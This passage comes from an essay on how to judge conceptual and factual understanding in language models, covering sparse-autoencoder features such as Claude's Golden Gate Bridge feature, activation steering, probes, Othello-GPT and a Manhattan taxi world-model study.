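One part of the study avoids most of these problems. Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the result was an example. The two answers conflicted in about 32% of cases for GPT-4o, about 31% for Claude 3.5, and under 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Interpreting this result requires no human comparison or expert labels. If a model presents two words as a near-rhyme and later answers that they are not one, at least one of its answers is wrong, though not necessarily the first. In a similar experiment, a model correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then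 marked its own answer as incorrect.

These rates are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and scores can change a lot in a single generation. On the grid puzzles in *ConceptARC at Scale*, for example, Qwen3-32B scored 10.50% and the newer, smaller Qwen3.5-27B scored 63.48%. More recent evidence about the gap between explaining and using comes from theory of mind. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares direct questions about what a character knows or believes with questions that require a model to apply that information. The gap was large on one benchmark, SimpleToM, but its size varied by model and task type. It also shrank with some interventions, including prompting models to reason step by step and showing them worked examples without changing their weights.

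If a prompt is enough to close part of the gap, the model had the ability in some form but did not use it spontaneously. Whether to call this understanding depends on whether the claim is about the model alone or the model with a suitable prompt. The model alone may fail the criterion that explanation and use should agree, even if the prompted model meets it.

### Systems that pass the same tests

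Critics of ability accounts object that two systems can give the same answer on every item tested and still work quite differently inside. LOOK-UP and EQUATION, for example, give the same answers for the times listed in LOOK-UP's table. Ability theorists reply that such systems differ in what they can do, and that a wider range of tests would show the difference.

The reply has a good record. BERT looked like a competent reasoner until researchers removed the clues. But adding more cases of the same kind doesn't make a test wider. A system that fails 1% of cases has a chance of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of passing 300 cases drawn at random from the same range. So 300 passes are decent evidence that it rarely fails within that range, but no evidence about cases outside it. Wittgenstein describes a pupil who adds 2 correctly in every exercise up to 1000. Asked to continue, he writes 1000, 1004,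 1008, 1012. More exercises below 1000 would not have revealed the problem, and a test up to 2000 would miss a pupil who starts making mistakes at 5000.

Someone also has to decide how to widen the test. The researchers who exposed BERT's reliance on word cues had first noticed that certain words predicted the answers, which gave them a hypothesis about how BERT was succeeding. Good behavioural tests often depend on such hypotheses about what happens inside a system. An ability theorist can accept this, since a tester can use ideas about the mechanism to choose the questions and still judge understanding by the answers. In practice, though, a purely behavioural inquiry is less self-sufficient than it sounds.

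The opposite worry is that if every pass leads to a harder test, no system can ever succeed. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024), which explores a functional definition of understanding alongside one that involves consciousness, describes how researchers who adopt the functional definition change their tests once machines pass them. Chess was a proxy for machine understanding for nearly fifty years, until machines played well and researchers dropped it. The complaint is fair when the new test has a new target, but less so when it covers more of the original one, as BERT's did. Fixing the target in advance lets us tell these cases apart.

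For some targets, no wider test exists. A test of addition modulo 113 can include all 12,769 sums, and a network that had stored the answers would get every one right, as would a network that adds. Asking about addition modulo 127 would change the target, and a network that accepts only numbers below 113 could not process all of the questions. The ability theorist can consistently say that both networks have complete functional understanding of addition modulo 113. But anyone who wants to know whether a network stores the sums or adds the numbers has to look inside it.

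## Judging conceptual understanding from how a model represents things

A model might answer questions about the Golden Gate Bridge by drawing on one representation of the bridge, or it might have learned a separate response to each phrase people use for it. Only the first model has conceptual understanding of the bridge. Correct answers may not show which kind of model it is, and we can have the same doubt about a model that adds correctly modulo 113.

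### Why predicting text favours a shared representation

Writers refer to the Golden Gate Bridge by name, as "the orange bridge in San Francisco", or in Greek or Korean. A model that predicts text has to continue all of these passages sensibly. Suppose there are 50 common ways to refer to the bridge and 40 facts about it that help predict what comes next. A model that linked each description to each fact separately would need 50 × 40 = 2,000 links. If every description leads to one representation of the bridge, which leads to the facts, the model needs only 50 + 40 = 90 links. The shared representation also helps with combinations that never occurred in training. If the model learned from English pages that the bridge opened in 1937, it can use that fact when someone asks in Greek.

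Beckmann and Queloz point out that the distinctions a model learns depend on the predictions they improve. Training will tend to produce a distinction between the Golden Gate Bridge and the Brooklyn Bridge if it reduces prediction error, but not otherwise. So a model's representations may not match human concepts, and some probably correspond to nothing that people have a word for.

This argument gives a reason to expect shared representations, but it doesn't show that a particular model has one for a particular thing, because a large model has enough weights to represent some things more than once.

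### Features as directions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a feature as a direction in a layer's activation space. We can measure how strongly the feature is present by how far the activation vector extends in that direction.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the activations are (3, 4), the reading is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If they are (4, −3), the reading is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−3) = 0. Both neurons are far from zero in both cases, so you can't tell from either neuron alone whether the feature is present.

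What a higher reading means depends on the feature. For redness, it may mean a redder object. But being the Golden Gate Bridge isn't a matter of degree, so for that feature Beckmann and Queloz interpret the number as how strongly the input suggests the bridge or makes it prominent.

A layer with 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 directions that are all exactly perpendicular. A model that deals with countless people, places and properties needs many more features than that. The superposition hypothesis is that models fit them in by using directions that are nearly perpendicular, at the cost of some interference between features. Suppose the directions for the Golden Gate Bridge and for sarcasm are 88 degrees apart. If the bridge feature has an activation of 10 and the text contains no sarcasm, a reading along the sarcasm direction still gives

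10 × cos 88° ≈ 0.35

A threshold removes this interference. If the next step ignores anything below 1, the 0.35 disappears and a real sarcasm activation of 10 gets through. But interference can add up: if thirty other features are active at 10, each 88 degrees from sarcasm, together they contribute 30 × 0.35 ≈ 10.5, which looks like strong sarcasm. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once. This is usually the case in text, since a passage about a bridge rarely involves quantum physics or a divorce.

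The gain from superposition depends on the number of dimensions. In 100 dimensions, a theorem called the Welch bound allows at most 113 directions if every pair must be within 2 degrees of perpendicular, which is only 13 more than the number of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, mathematicians can construct more than eight million directions with every pair within 1 degree of perpendicular. Trained models may not pack their features nearly so well, but a space that size has room for far more features than dimensions.

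### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Because each neuron can take part in many features, researchers can't read the features off the neurons one at a time. They train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to do the separating. The SAE takes an activation vector x from the model and gives each of its own features an activation:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

It then tries to rebuild x by adding up the directions dᵢ of the active features, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant vector c:

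x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts w, b, c and d to reduce the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so it pushes most features to zero on any given input, and λ sets the balance between the two. An SAE usually has far more features than the layer has neurons. Without the second term, it could simply copy the activations across and separate nothing.

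The SAE's features come unlabeled, so researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and propose a label, or have a language model propose one.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this method on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE never activated in a sample of ten million tokens, which left around 12 million that did. One of these was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge.

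That description is so far only a hypothesis about what the feature represents. A judge can test it against five criteria:

1. Sensitivity: the feature responds to the bridge across wordings, languages and images.
2. Specificity: the feature responds most strongly only to the bridge.
3. Causal role: changing the feature changes the model's behaviour in a way that fits the label.
4. Reliance: the model depends on the feature when it deals successfully with the bridge.
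5. Correctness: the feature can be misapplied, so that there is a difference between correct and incorrect use.

### Does the feature respond to the bridge, and only to the bridge?

To check sensitivity, Templeton and colleagues took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. In every example they show, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE had learned its features from text alone. These inputs have very little in common on the surface, and a detector for the English words "Golden Gate" would have missed most of them.

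The evidence is weaker than Beckmann and Queloz suggest when they write that the feature activates reliably in response to references to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues call the Wikipedia test a basic check, and say they had trouble measuring sensitivity rigorously because it is hard to generate an unbiased sample of texts about a concept. An encyclopedia's opening sentence is also an easy case, because it describes its subject directly. A harder test would measure how often the feature activates on passages that never name the bridge, such as a commuter's complaint about fog and tolls on the way in from Marin County.

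They measured specificity more thoroughly. They drew about 1,000 activations of the feature and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well each matched the label, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). They also checked some of the ratings by hand. The strong activations matched the label closely. Some weaker ones were responses to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments.

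*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical response, objects that most of the time when the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge, so naming features after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security. The objection is compatible with the high ratings, because weak activations can greatly outnumber strong ones. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the strongest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour, and that very weak ones may not mean much. They found that setting weak activations to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse.

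That is a reasonable answer, but while raising the threshold makes an activation more likely to concern the bridge, it also makes the feature more likely to miss passages about the bridge. In the extreme, a feature that responded only to the exact words "Golden Gate Bridge" would be perfectly specific but wouldn't unite different descriptions of the bridge. High specificity is therefore impressive only if sensitivity stays high at the same threshold, and nobody measured sensitivity well.

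### Does the model use the feature?

Someone can accept all of this and still deny that the feature represents the bridge. Any system that predicts text efficiently will contain variables that correlate with what the text is about, and these variables may have no effect on the output. In the same way, the noise of a car engine carries information about the car's speed but doesn't move the car.

Templeton and colleagues answered this worry with an intervention called steering. They fixed the feature's activation at a chosen value, whatever the input, and let the model continue from there. When they set it to ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic also briefly let the public talk to a steered version, and *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model's responses began to focus on the bridge. When asked about its physical form, the normal model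 replied that it was an AI and had none, while the steered one described its "beautiful orange color" and suspension cables.

The researchers chose the label only by looking at texts that activated the feature. They then steered the model in conversations where the feature was inactive, and its behaviour changed as the label had led them to expect. This makes the result stronger evidence, because a feature that only happened to correlate with the labelled concept would be unlikely to produce that change.

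Still, the model never meets a value ten times the normal maximum in ordinary use. Steering shows that the later layers turn activity in this direction into talk about the bridge, but not that the model needs the feature to answer an ordinary question about the bridge correctly. Beckmann and Queloz report a stricter condition, set by Yetman in *Representation in large language models* (2025) and by Williams (2026). Under this condition, a feature represents something only if the model uses it in a way that explains why the model succeeds at its task. To test that, a researcher should turn the feature down and see whether the model starts to fail.

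Another feature of Claude 3 Sonnet comes closer to meeting this condition. It responded to a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and to division by zero and other faults in code, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When Templeton and colleagues amplified the feature on correct code, the model produced an error message even though there was no error. When they set it to a large negative value on code with the misspelled name, the model predicted the result of the correct code instead of the error. The model had predicted the error before this change, so suppressing the feature made it wrong in the way the feature's label would lead us to expect.

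A further experiment used ordinary activations and set features to zero one at a time. The model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five features whose removal most weakened the correct answer, Sacramento, were for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The model relied on different features when the researchers asked about his team's biggest rival instead. The features for Bryant and the Lakers still mattered, but those for California and Los Angeles had little effect. Templeton and colleagues admit that they partly cherry-picked the example, and that some other prompts revealed no interesting intermediate steps.

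The experiment also shows that a list of strongly active features is a poor guide to what a model is using. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and just three of the ten most active features were among the ten that mattered most to the answer.

### Can the feature be wrong?

People who have a concept can misapply it. A tourist who points at San Francisco's Bay Bridge and says "the Golden Gate" has made a mistake, because the tourist's concept is only of the Golden Gate Bridge. If a model's feature responds to both bridges, it's not obvious that responding to the Bay Bridge is an error, because the feature might accurately represent large suspension bridges in San Francisco.

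Millière and Buckner illustrate the difficulty with the example of a frog. Suppose a state in the frog's brain occurs in response to flies and sometimes to bees. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents flies-or-bees and is never wrong. To count the response to bees as an error, we need a standard that doesn't depend on what causes the state. On one proposal, a state represents what it has the function of detecting, and training can give a network's states functions much as evolution gives them to organs. On another view, it's enough that others can judge the system's uses as right or wrong.

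Steered Claude's misdescription of itself as a bridge shows that a feature's content can explain the form an error takes. It doesn't show that the feature can be wrong by itself, because the researchers caused the error. In a clearer example, Templeton and colleagues amplified a feature for addition while the model was reading a small program that multiplied 1 by 2. The model treated the multiplication as addition and worked out the result, answering 3 and explaining that the program returned the sum of the two numbers.

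Millière and Buckner describe a test that applies to naturally occurring errors and builds on *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). Suppose a model gives a singular subject a plural verb. A researcher uses a probe, a small model trained to detect a property from the activations, to check whether they encode the subject as plural. If they do, she shifts the activations towards singular and changes nothing else. If the model then produces the correct verb, this is evidence that it had misrepresented the subject as plural and that the misrepresentation caused the error.

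The same procedure would work for the bridge. A judge could collect questions about the Bay Bridge that the unsteered model answers with facts about the Golden Gate, and check whether the Golden Gate feature is strongly active. If turning it down produces the right answers, the model had mistaken one bridge for the other. If the feature was inactive, the error came from somewhere else, perhaps a false statement in the training text. The judge has to decide beforehand which bridge the feature is supposed to represent, so the test can support a theory of correctness but can't replace one.

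### Features reported since 2024

Some later findings show greater sensitivity than the bridge example. Beckmann and Queloz describe an "eye" feature that Tarng and colleagues reported in 2025. It responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and the carets in "^_^", and even to the lines of code that draw eyes in an image file. A colon rarely stands for an eye, so the feature must depend on the surrounding text, which a simple word detector could not do.

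Other features concern the conversation or the model itself. Beckmann and Queloz mention studies from 2025 that found features for recognising a joke, spotting a request to summarise, and how confident the model is that it knows something about a person or place. It's easy to read too much into such labels. When discussing their deception features, Templeton and colleagues had already warned that knowing about lies is different from telling them. Likewise, a confidence feature may be active just because the text discusses confidence. To check whether it reflects the model's own confidence, a researcher can test whether it predicts which questions the model gets right, and whether changing it makes the model answer or decline.

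### Problems with sparse autoencoders

All this evidence depends on the SAE having found features that the model uses. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had no independent standard to check the features against. They trained the SAEs to reconstruct activations sparsely and hoped that this would also produce the model's own features.

One difficulty is that the features change with the size of the SAE. The smallest SAE had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. Researchers call this splitting. It matters for conceptual understanding because the claim is that *one* representation unites many appearances. If the number of features depends on the SAE's size, it may be a fact about the SAE rather than about Claude. A defender can reply that the eleven directions lie close together, so the model may well have a general representation of San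 Francisco with finer distinctions inside it, just as people have concepts of both a city and its neighbourhoods. This seems plausible, but a judge should then look for unity in how a group of related directions behaves, and check that a result holds across SAEs of different sizes.

Absorption is a less visible problem. Suppose the model represents the Golden Gate Bridge as a famous landmark. An SAE could describe a passage about the bridge with two active features, one for landmarks and one for the bridge. The sparsity penalty is smaller if the bridge feature's direction also includes the landmark part, because then only one feature needs to be active. The landmark feature will then activate for the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum but not for the Golden Gate Bridge. A researcher who tested it would mistake this gap in the SAE for a gap in the model's concept of a landmark.

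SAEs also miss some concepts altogether. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest SAE. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. Templeton and colleagues estimated that an SAE would need around a billion active features to find one dedicated to something mentioned once in a billion tokens. A model might also represent some things by combining features, without a dedicated feature for each. In their example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. Failure to find a feature is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the concept.

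The most serious challenge came from an experiment on untrained networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia models, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then wrote an explanation of each sampled feature and used it to tell correctly marked examples of the feature's activity from incorrectly marked ones. The model should do well at this if its explanations are good.

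In many settings, especially with the larger models, it did about as well on features from the random networks as on those from the trained ones. It did much worse, near chance, on a control in which the same word received a new random vector each time it appeared. This suggests that features from random networks are interpretable because a random network scrambles a given word, such as "bridge", in a similar way each time. An SAE can pick out that pattern, and "responds to the word *bridge*" is an excellent explanation of the resulting feature, even though the network has learned nothing about bridges.

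Heap and colleagues did find that features from later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect of more abstract features, while features in the random networks responded to only one or a few tokens at every layer. They conclude that a high average score for interpretability is not enough to show that an SAE has found learned features, and recommend routine comparisons with random networks.

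This seriously weakens the argument that "the SAE found millions of interpretable features, so the model has millions of concepts". It does much less to weaken the case for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. A random network has nothing that would represent Korean text, Greek text and a photograph of the bridge along the same direction, and steering it would not produce coherent text about the bridge, because it can't produce coherent text at all. The evidence for a concept comes from passing demanding tests like these, and a readable label is only the reason for running them. Templeton and colleagues chose the four features they examined in most detail, including the bridge, because they had straightforward interpretations, so the other features may not do as well.

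### Links between concepts

Kelly cautions in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that a system with an internal representation of spatial relations does not automatically understand space. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) makes a similar distinction. It concludes that LLMs have robust internal representations but leaves open whether they have the stable dispositions to act that a mind may need. One reason for caution is that a feature could meet every criterion so far and still work like a label, grouping all the appearances of a thing without connecting them to anything else.

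Many philosophers hold that having a concept also involves mastering its links to other concepts. Someone who could pick out the bachelors in any room but did not know that bachelors are unmarried would not have the concept of a bachelor, because having it requires connecting it with "unmarried" and "man".

Beckmann and Queloz explain how a transformer could store such links. Besides attention, each layer contains a block called a multi-layer perceptron, which works on one token's vector at a time. In an idealised case, one neuron in the block takes the activation along the "bachelor" direction, subtracts a threshold, multiplies what is left by separate weights for "unmarried" and "man", and adds the results to those directions. With a threshold of 1 and weights of 0.9 and 0.8, a "bachelor" activation of 10 leaves 9, so the block adds 8.1 to "unmarried" and 7.2 to "man". In "bachelor's degree",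 information from the surrounding words should keep the activation low. If it is 0.5, which is below the threshold, the block adds nothing. Real models spread each step over many neurons, but the principle is the same.

To test whether a model has such a link, a researcher could strengthen its internal representation of "bachelor" while it processes a sentence that doesn't mention marriage, then check whether "unmarried" becomes more active and whether the model now denies that the man has a wife. The denial matters because text also associates bachelors with parties and untidy flats, but a bachelor can have a tidy flat without contradiction. A model that treats "the bachelor's wife" as merely uncommon, like "the bachelor's spotless kitchen", has learned which words go together but not that a bachelor can't have a wife.

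Millière and Buckner question whether correlations learned from text amount to the inferential links that make up a concept or only imitate them. They also mention an older problem. If every link helps determine what a concept is, changing any link changes the concept, and no two people ever share one, let alone a person and a model. A judge can avoid most of this problem by choosing a few core links in advance and testing those. The approach also has an advantage for concepts such as "justice" or "perpetual motion machine". Sensitivity and specificity are hard to test here because there is no single object to photograph or detect, but text contains abundant evidence of how these concepts relate to others.

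The core links for the Golden Gate Bridge are that it is a bridge and that it spans something. Its colour, opening year and chief engineer could have been different, and a model that has them wrong may still represent the right bridge.

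## Judging whether a model represents facts and changing situations

A model can have a feature for Marie Curie that responds to her name in any language, and another for physicists, without any connection between them. It would then have both concepts but not the fact that Curie was a physicist. Beckmann and Queloz require a link between such concepts for factual understanding. A model can learn this link only from evidence about the world, since Curie might have become a schoolteacher, whereas the link between "bachelor" and "unmarried" follows from what the words mean.

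### How a layer recalls a fact

The multi-layer perceptron that links "bachelor" to "unmarried" can also store facts. In an idealised example, a model has just processed the words "Marie Curie", and attention has copied information about "Marie" into the vector for "Curie":

1. The vector has an activation of 5 for the first name "Marie" and 5 for the surname "Curie". The layer's first set of weights adds them, which gives 10.
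2. The layer subtracts a threshold of 7, which leaves 3. For "Marie Antoinette" or "Pierre Curie", only one of the two names is active. The result is then 5 − 7 = −2, which the layer sets to 0.
3. A second set of weights turns the 3 into activations for what the model has learned about Marie Curie. With weights of 2 for "is a physicist" and 1.5 for "born in Warsaw", the layer adds 6 and 4.5 in those directions.
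4. If the text continues "worked as a", attention carries the "is a physicist" activation to the last word, where it makes "physicist" a likely next token.

Experiments support the outline of this account. Beckmann and Queloz cite 2023 interventions by Geva and colleagues and others that traced most recall to multi-layer perceptrons working on the subject's own tokens (here, "Marie Curie"). Attention also recalls some facts. Other parts of the account are still guesses. For example, a "year 1900" feature could suppress the usual link between the Golden Gate Bridge and San Francisco, since the bridge did not exist then, but Beckmann and Queloz know of no test of this.

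The example also depends on the recalled feature being "is a physicist" and not just "physics". If activity for Curie only raises activity for physics, the model has an association that would fit a physicist's biographer equally well. A judge should therefore also test the model on people with close ties to a field they never worked in. The judge should also refer to Curie by description instead of by name, for example as "the first person to win two Nobel Prizes". Finally, the judge must check that the stored connection is true, because a model that linked Curie to "is a novelist" would recall it by the same four steps.

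### Situations that change as the input goes on

Links like these are stored in the weights, which are fixed after training, so they cover what Beckmann and Queloz call static facts. They are little help with a story such as "The keys are in the drawer. Ben moves them to a box. Ana puts the box in the van." The keys' location changes from sentence to sentence, and this sequence may not have appeared in the training data. For dynamic factual understanding, the model has to represent the situation in its activations and revise that representation as the text continues. Researchers often call such a representation a world model. Chen and colleagues use the term for a representation that preserves the structure of what it represents.

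A model that simply favoured the last place mentioned would also answer "the van". To find out whether a model represents the situation, researchers train a probe. They choose a property, such as "the keys are in the van", and a layer of the network. They run the network on many texts, record the layer's activations x for each one, and label each text according to whether it has the property. A linear probe then learns a list of weights w and a number b so that the score

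w · x + b

is positive when the property is present and negative when it is absent. Suppose the layer has two neurons, w is (2, −1) and b is −1. Activations of (3, 1) give 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the probe's answer is that the keys are in the van. Activations of (1, 3) give 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, so its answer is that they are not. The points that score exactly 0 form a straight line between the two groups, or a flat surface if the layer has more neurons. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on new texts.

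As with features, a property that a probe can read off the activations may have no effect on the output. A probe might recover the length of a film review from a network that judges only whether the review is favourable. The probe may also have learned the wrong property. If every text with the keys in the van mentions a van and no other text does, the probe may be detecting the mention of a van rather than the location of the keys. Non-linear probes are themselves small neural networks, so they can do part of the computation that the researcher wants to credit to the larger network.

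Two checks from the work on sparse autoencoders also help here: comparing the model with a random network and intervening on its activations. The best-known studies of how models represent a changing situation used both.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and every trapped disc changes colour. A single move can flip discs in several directions, so knowing that Black played on a square three moves ago doesn't tell you what colour is there now.

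*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained to continue lists of Othello moves. Each move was a token for one of the 60 squares where players can place a disc, and the input contained no board, no rules and nothing to show that C4 is next to B4. One version was trained on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves, and another on about 140,000 championship games. On new games, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

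To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another version without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games. The new version still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

They then trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to classify it as black, white or empty. The linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer, only a little better than the 27 to 29% for probes on an untrained network. The non-linear probes' error rate fell to 1.7%, or about one wrong square per board, on the version trained on random games, but stayed at around 26% on the untrained network. The non-linear probes therefore could not have recovered the board from just any scrambled record of the moves.

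*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect each disc's colour. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and it represents each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. The activations that correspond to black on one turn therefore correspond to white on the next, so no single flat surface can separate black from white. Linear probes trained to detect "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for probes trained on colours.

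Both teams also edited the board that the probes had found. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, for example from a white disc on E6 to a black one. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed as an error. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by a simpler method. They added the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for a square to the activations, which left 0.10 errors when they flipped a disc and 0.02 when they erased one.

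Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on all the synthetic games, every model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. Because probes have weaknesses, Yuan and Søgaard instead looked for a linear mapping from one model's activations to another's for the same game. The activations matched closely, and in some cases accuracy reached 99% even when the method had no matching pairs to learn from.

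Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence than the earlier studies. This makes it unlikely that the board representation is a quirk of one network or one kind of probe. But models trained on the same games could also converge on the same shortcuts, and similar activations don't show that any of the models uses them, so the edits seem to be stronger evidence. Accuracy on the next move also overstates how well these models carry a game forward. If each move had an independent 0.1% chance of being illegal, about 0.2% of two-move continuations would go wrong, but the actual figure was between 2.8% and 6.2%.

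### The climate-model objection

Beckmann and Queloz discuss the sceptical reply that the non-linear probes may have computed the Othello board from activations that didn't represent it. The comparison is with a climate model, which calculates quantities such as wind and temperature at many points. It may have no variable for a jet stream, a fast, narrow current of air high in the atmosphere. An expert could still write a program that finds the jet streams in its numbers, but we wouldn't say that the model understands jet streams.

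The first of Beckmann and Queloz's three answers is linearity. A linear probe only multiplies and adds, so if it can recover every square, the network must already have arranged the information in a simple form. This answers the worry that the probe, rather than the network, computed the board state, but it doesn't defeat the objection alone. Comparing a weighted sum of high-altitude westerly winds with a threshold would probably detect many jet streams too. A simple format may also be easier to achieve than it looks, since *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeded even on a one-layer Othello-GPT.

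The second answer is that the representation has the same structure as the board, whereas an ordinary program could store neighbouring squares at unrelated addresses in memory. When Beckmann and Queloz projected the probes' directions for the squares into two dimensions, neighbouring squares lay next to each other, and the rows and columns formed rough lines. However, Li and colleagues had found a jumbled version of the grid even with an untrained network, so some of the pattern may come from the probing method. Beckmann and Queloz also acknowledge that they didn't test whether the network uses this arrangement, so the result may show only that the directions resemble the board.

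The third answer, that the representation has the right causal effects, is the most convincing. Nanda and colleagues changed the network's representation of a square by adding a fixed direction, and the network then predicted the moves that would be legal on the new board. A sceptic could reply that changing the winds in a climate model also moves the jet stream and changes the weather, but that requires altering many variables, in a different way for each jet stream. The simple format and the causal effect together are stronger evidence than either alone.

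Even so, the network may not rely equally on its representation of the board throughout a game. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates this representation and then uses it to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this order by finding the earliest layer at which the probes read all 64 squares correctly, and the earliest at which the network's provisional predictions were all legal. From about move 30, the predictions were sometimes all legal at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. As the board fills up, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so the network may be able to use a shortcut to predict legal moves without representing the whole board.

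Beckmann and Queloz suggest that the network may switch from tracking the board to simpler methods, but it seems to keep using the board alongside something else. When Nanda and colleagues edited the network's representation of the board in 1,000 late positions, its predictions still changed correctly, with only 0.112 errors on average.

### A taxi model with impossible streets

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that correct next moves are weak evidence of a world model. For example, a variant of Connect 4 could have seven columns, each a thousand discs high, with players continuing until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

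Researchers trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, using a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route was written as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after distances were altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. Nearly all the next turns the models predicted were legal. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of starting points and destinations.

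Vafa and colleagues then took pairs of different routes that reached the same intersection and had the same destination, so the taxi could legally continue in the same ways after either one. They generated 30 continuations after the first route and checked whether the model also allowed them after the second. A single mismatch counted as a failure. The model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50.

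They also drew the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk model's routes, adding a street wherever a route needed one that didn't exist. Some streets on the map were labelled north-west but ran east, and others would have needed flyovers. To see whether occasional errors could explain this, they took correct routes and added random errors at the same rate as the model's. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

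The comparison with Othello-GPT suggests three criteria beyond correct next moves. Different histories that lead to the same situation should allow the same continuations (coherence). Changing the represented situation should change the output to suit the new one (causal use). The system should also still work after something pushes it off its usual course (robustness to detours). Vafa and colleagues tested coherence and robustness to detours in both domains, creating detours by replacing some of a model's moves with the legal move it had ranked lowest.

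| Model | Coherence score | Valid routes or games with 10% detours | With 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT, random games | 0.98 | 99% | 97% |
| Othello-GPT, championship games | 0.00 | 1% | 0% |
| Taxi model, shortest routes | 0.10 | 6% | 0% |
| Taxi model, random walks | 0.50 | 100% | 93% |

Only the Othello-GPT trained on random games does well throughout, and it also passed the editing tests for causal use. The championship version shows that weaker signs can mislead. Its predictions depended on squares all over the board, which Beckmann and Queloz take as evidence that it treats the facts about a position as a connected system. Yet it got the lowest score for coherence and performed badly after a few unexpected moves. Its training may help explain this, because it learned from far fewer games, and the experts who played them rarely reach the positions that such moves create.

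### Looking for the map inside the taxi model

Vafa and colleagues concluded from these tests that their models were far from recovering the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's activations and reached a different conclusion. They could read the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections, and could usually recover which intersection a given street led to.

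To test whether the model uses the represented position, they edited it to place the taxi at a different intersection next to its destination, where it would need a different turn. In 200 such cases, the model chose the new turn 93% of the time. It did so 8% of the time when the edit used random intersections, and never without an edit. The intersections' latitude and longitude were also readable, but, as with the grid in Othello-GPT, Beckmann and colleagues didn't show that the model uses this layout.

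They explain the impossible streets by interference between features. The directions for thousands of intersections share a small part of the activation space, and the average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour is about 48 degrees. At that angle, an activation of 10 for one intersection produces a reading of about 6.7 for the other. This usually does little harm, partly because intersections with similar directions tend to allow the same moves. But when a taxi has made many moves and is still far from its destination, the signal for its true position weakens, and the model may make a turn that would be legal at another intersection. Taxis were in this situation at 0.1% of the positions in training and 5.4% of those in the test that produced the map. If this explanation is right, the errors were not random, so the comparison with randomly corrupted routes could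 not rule out that the model had a good map but used it badly.

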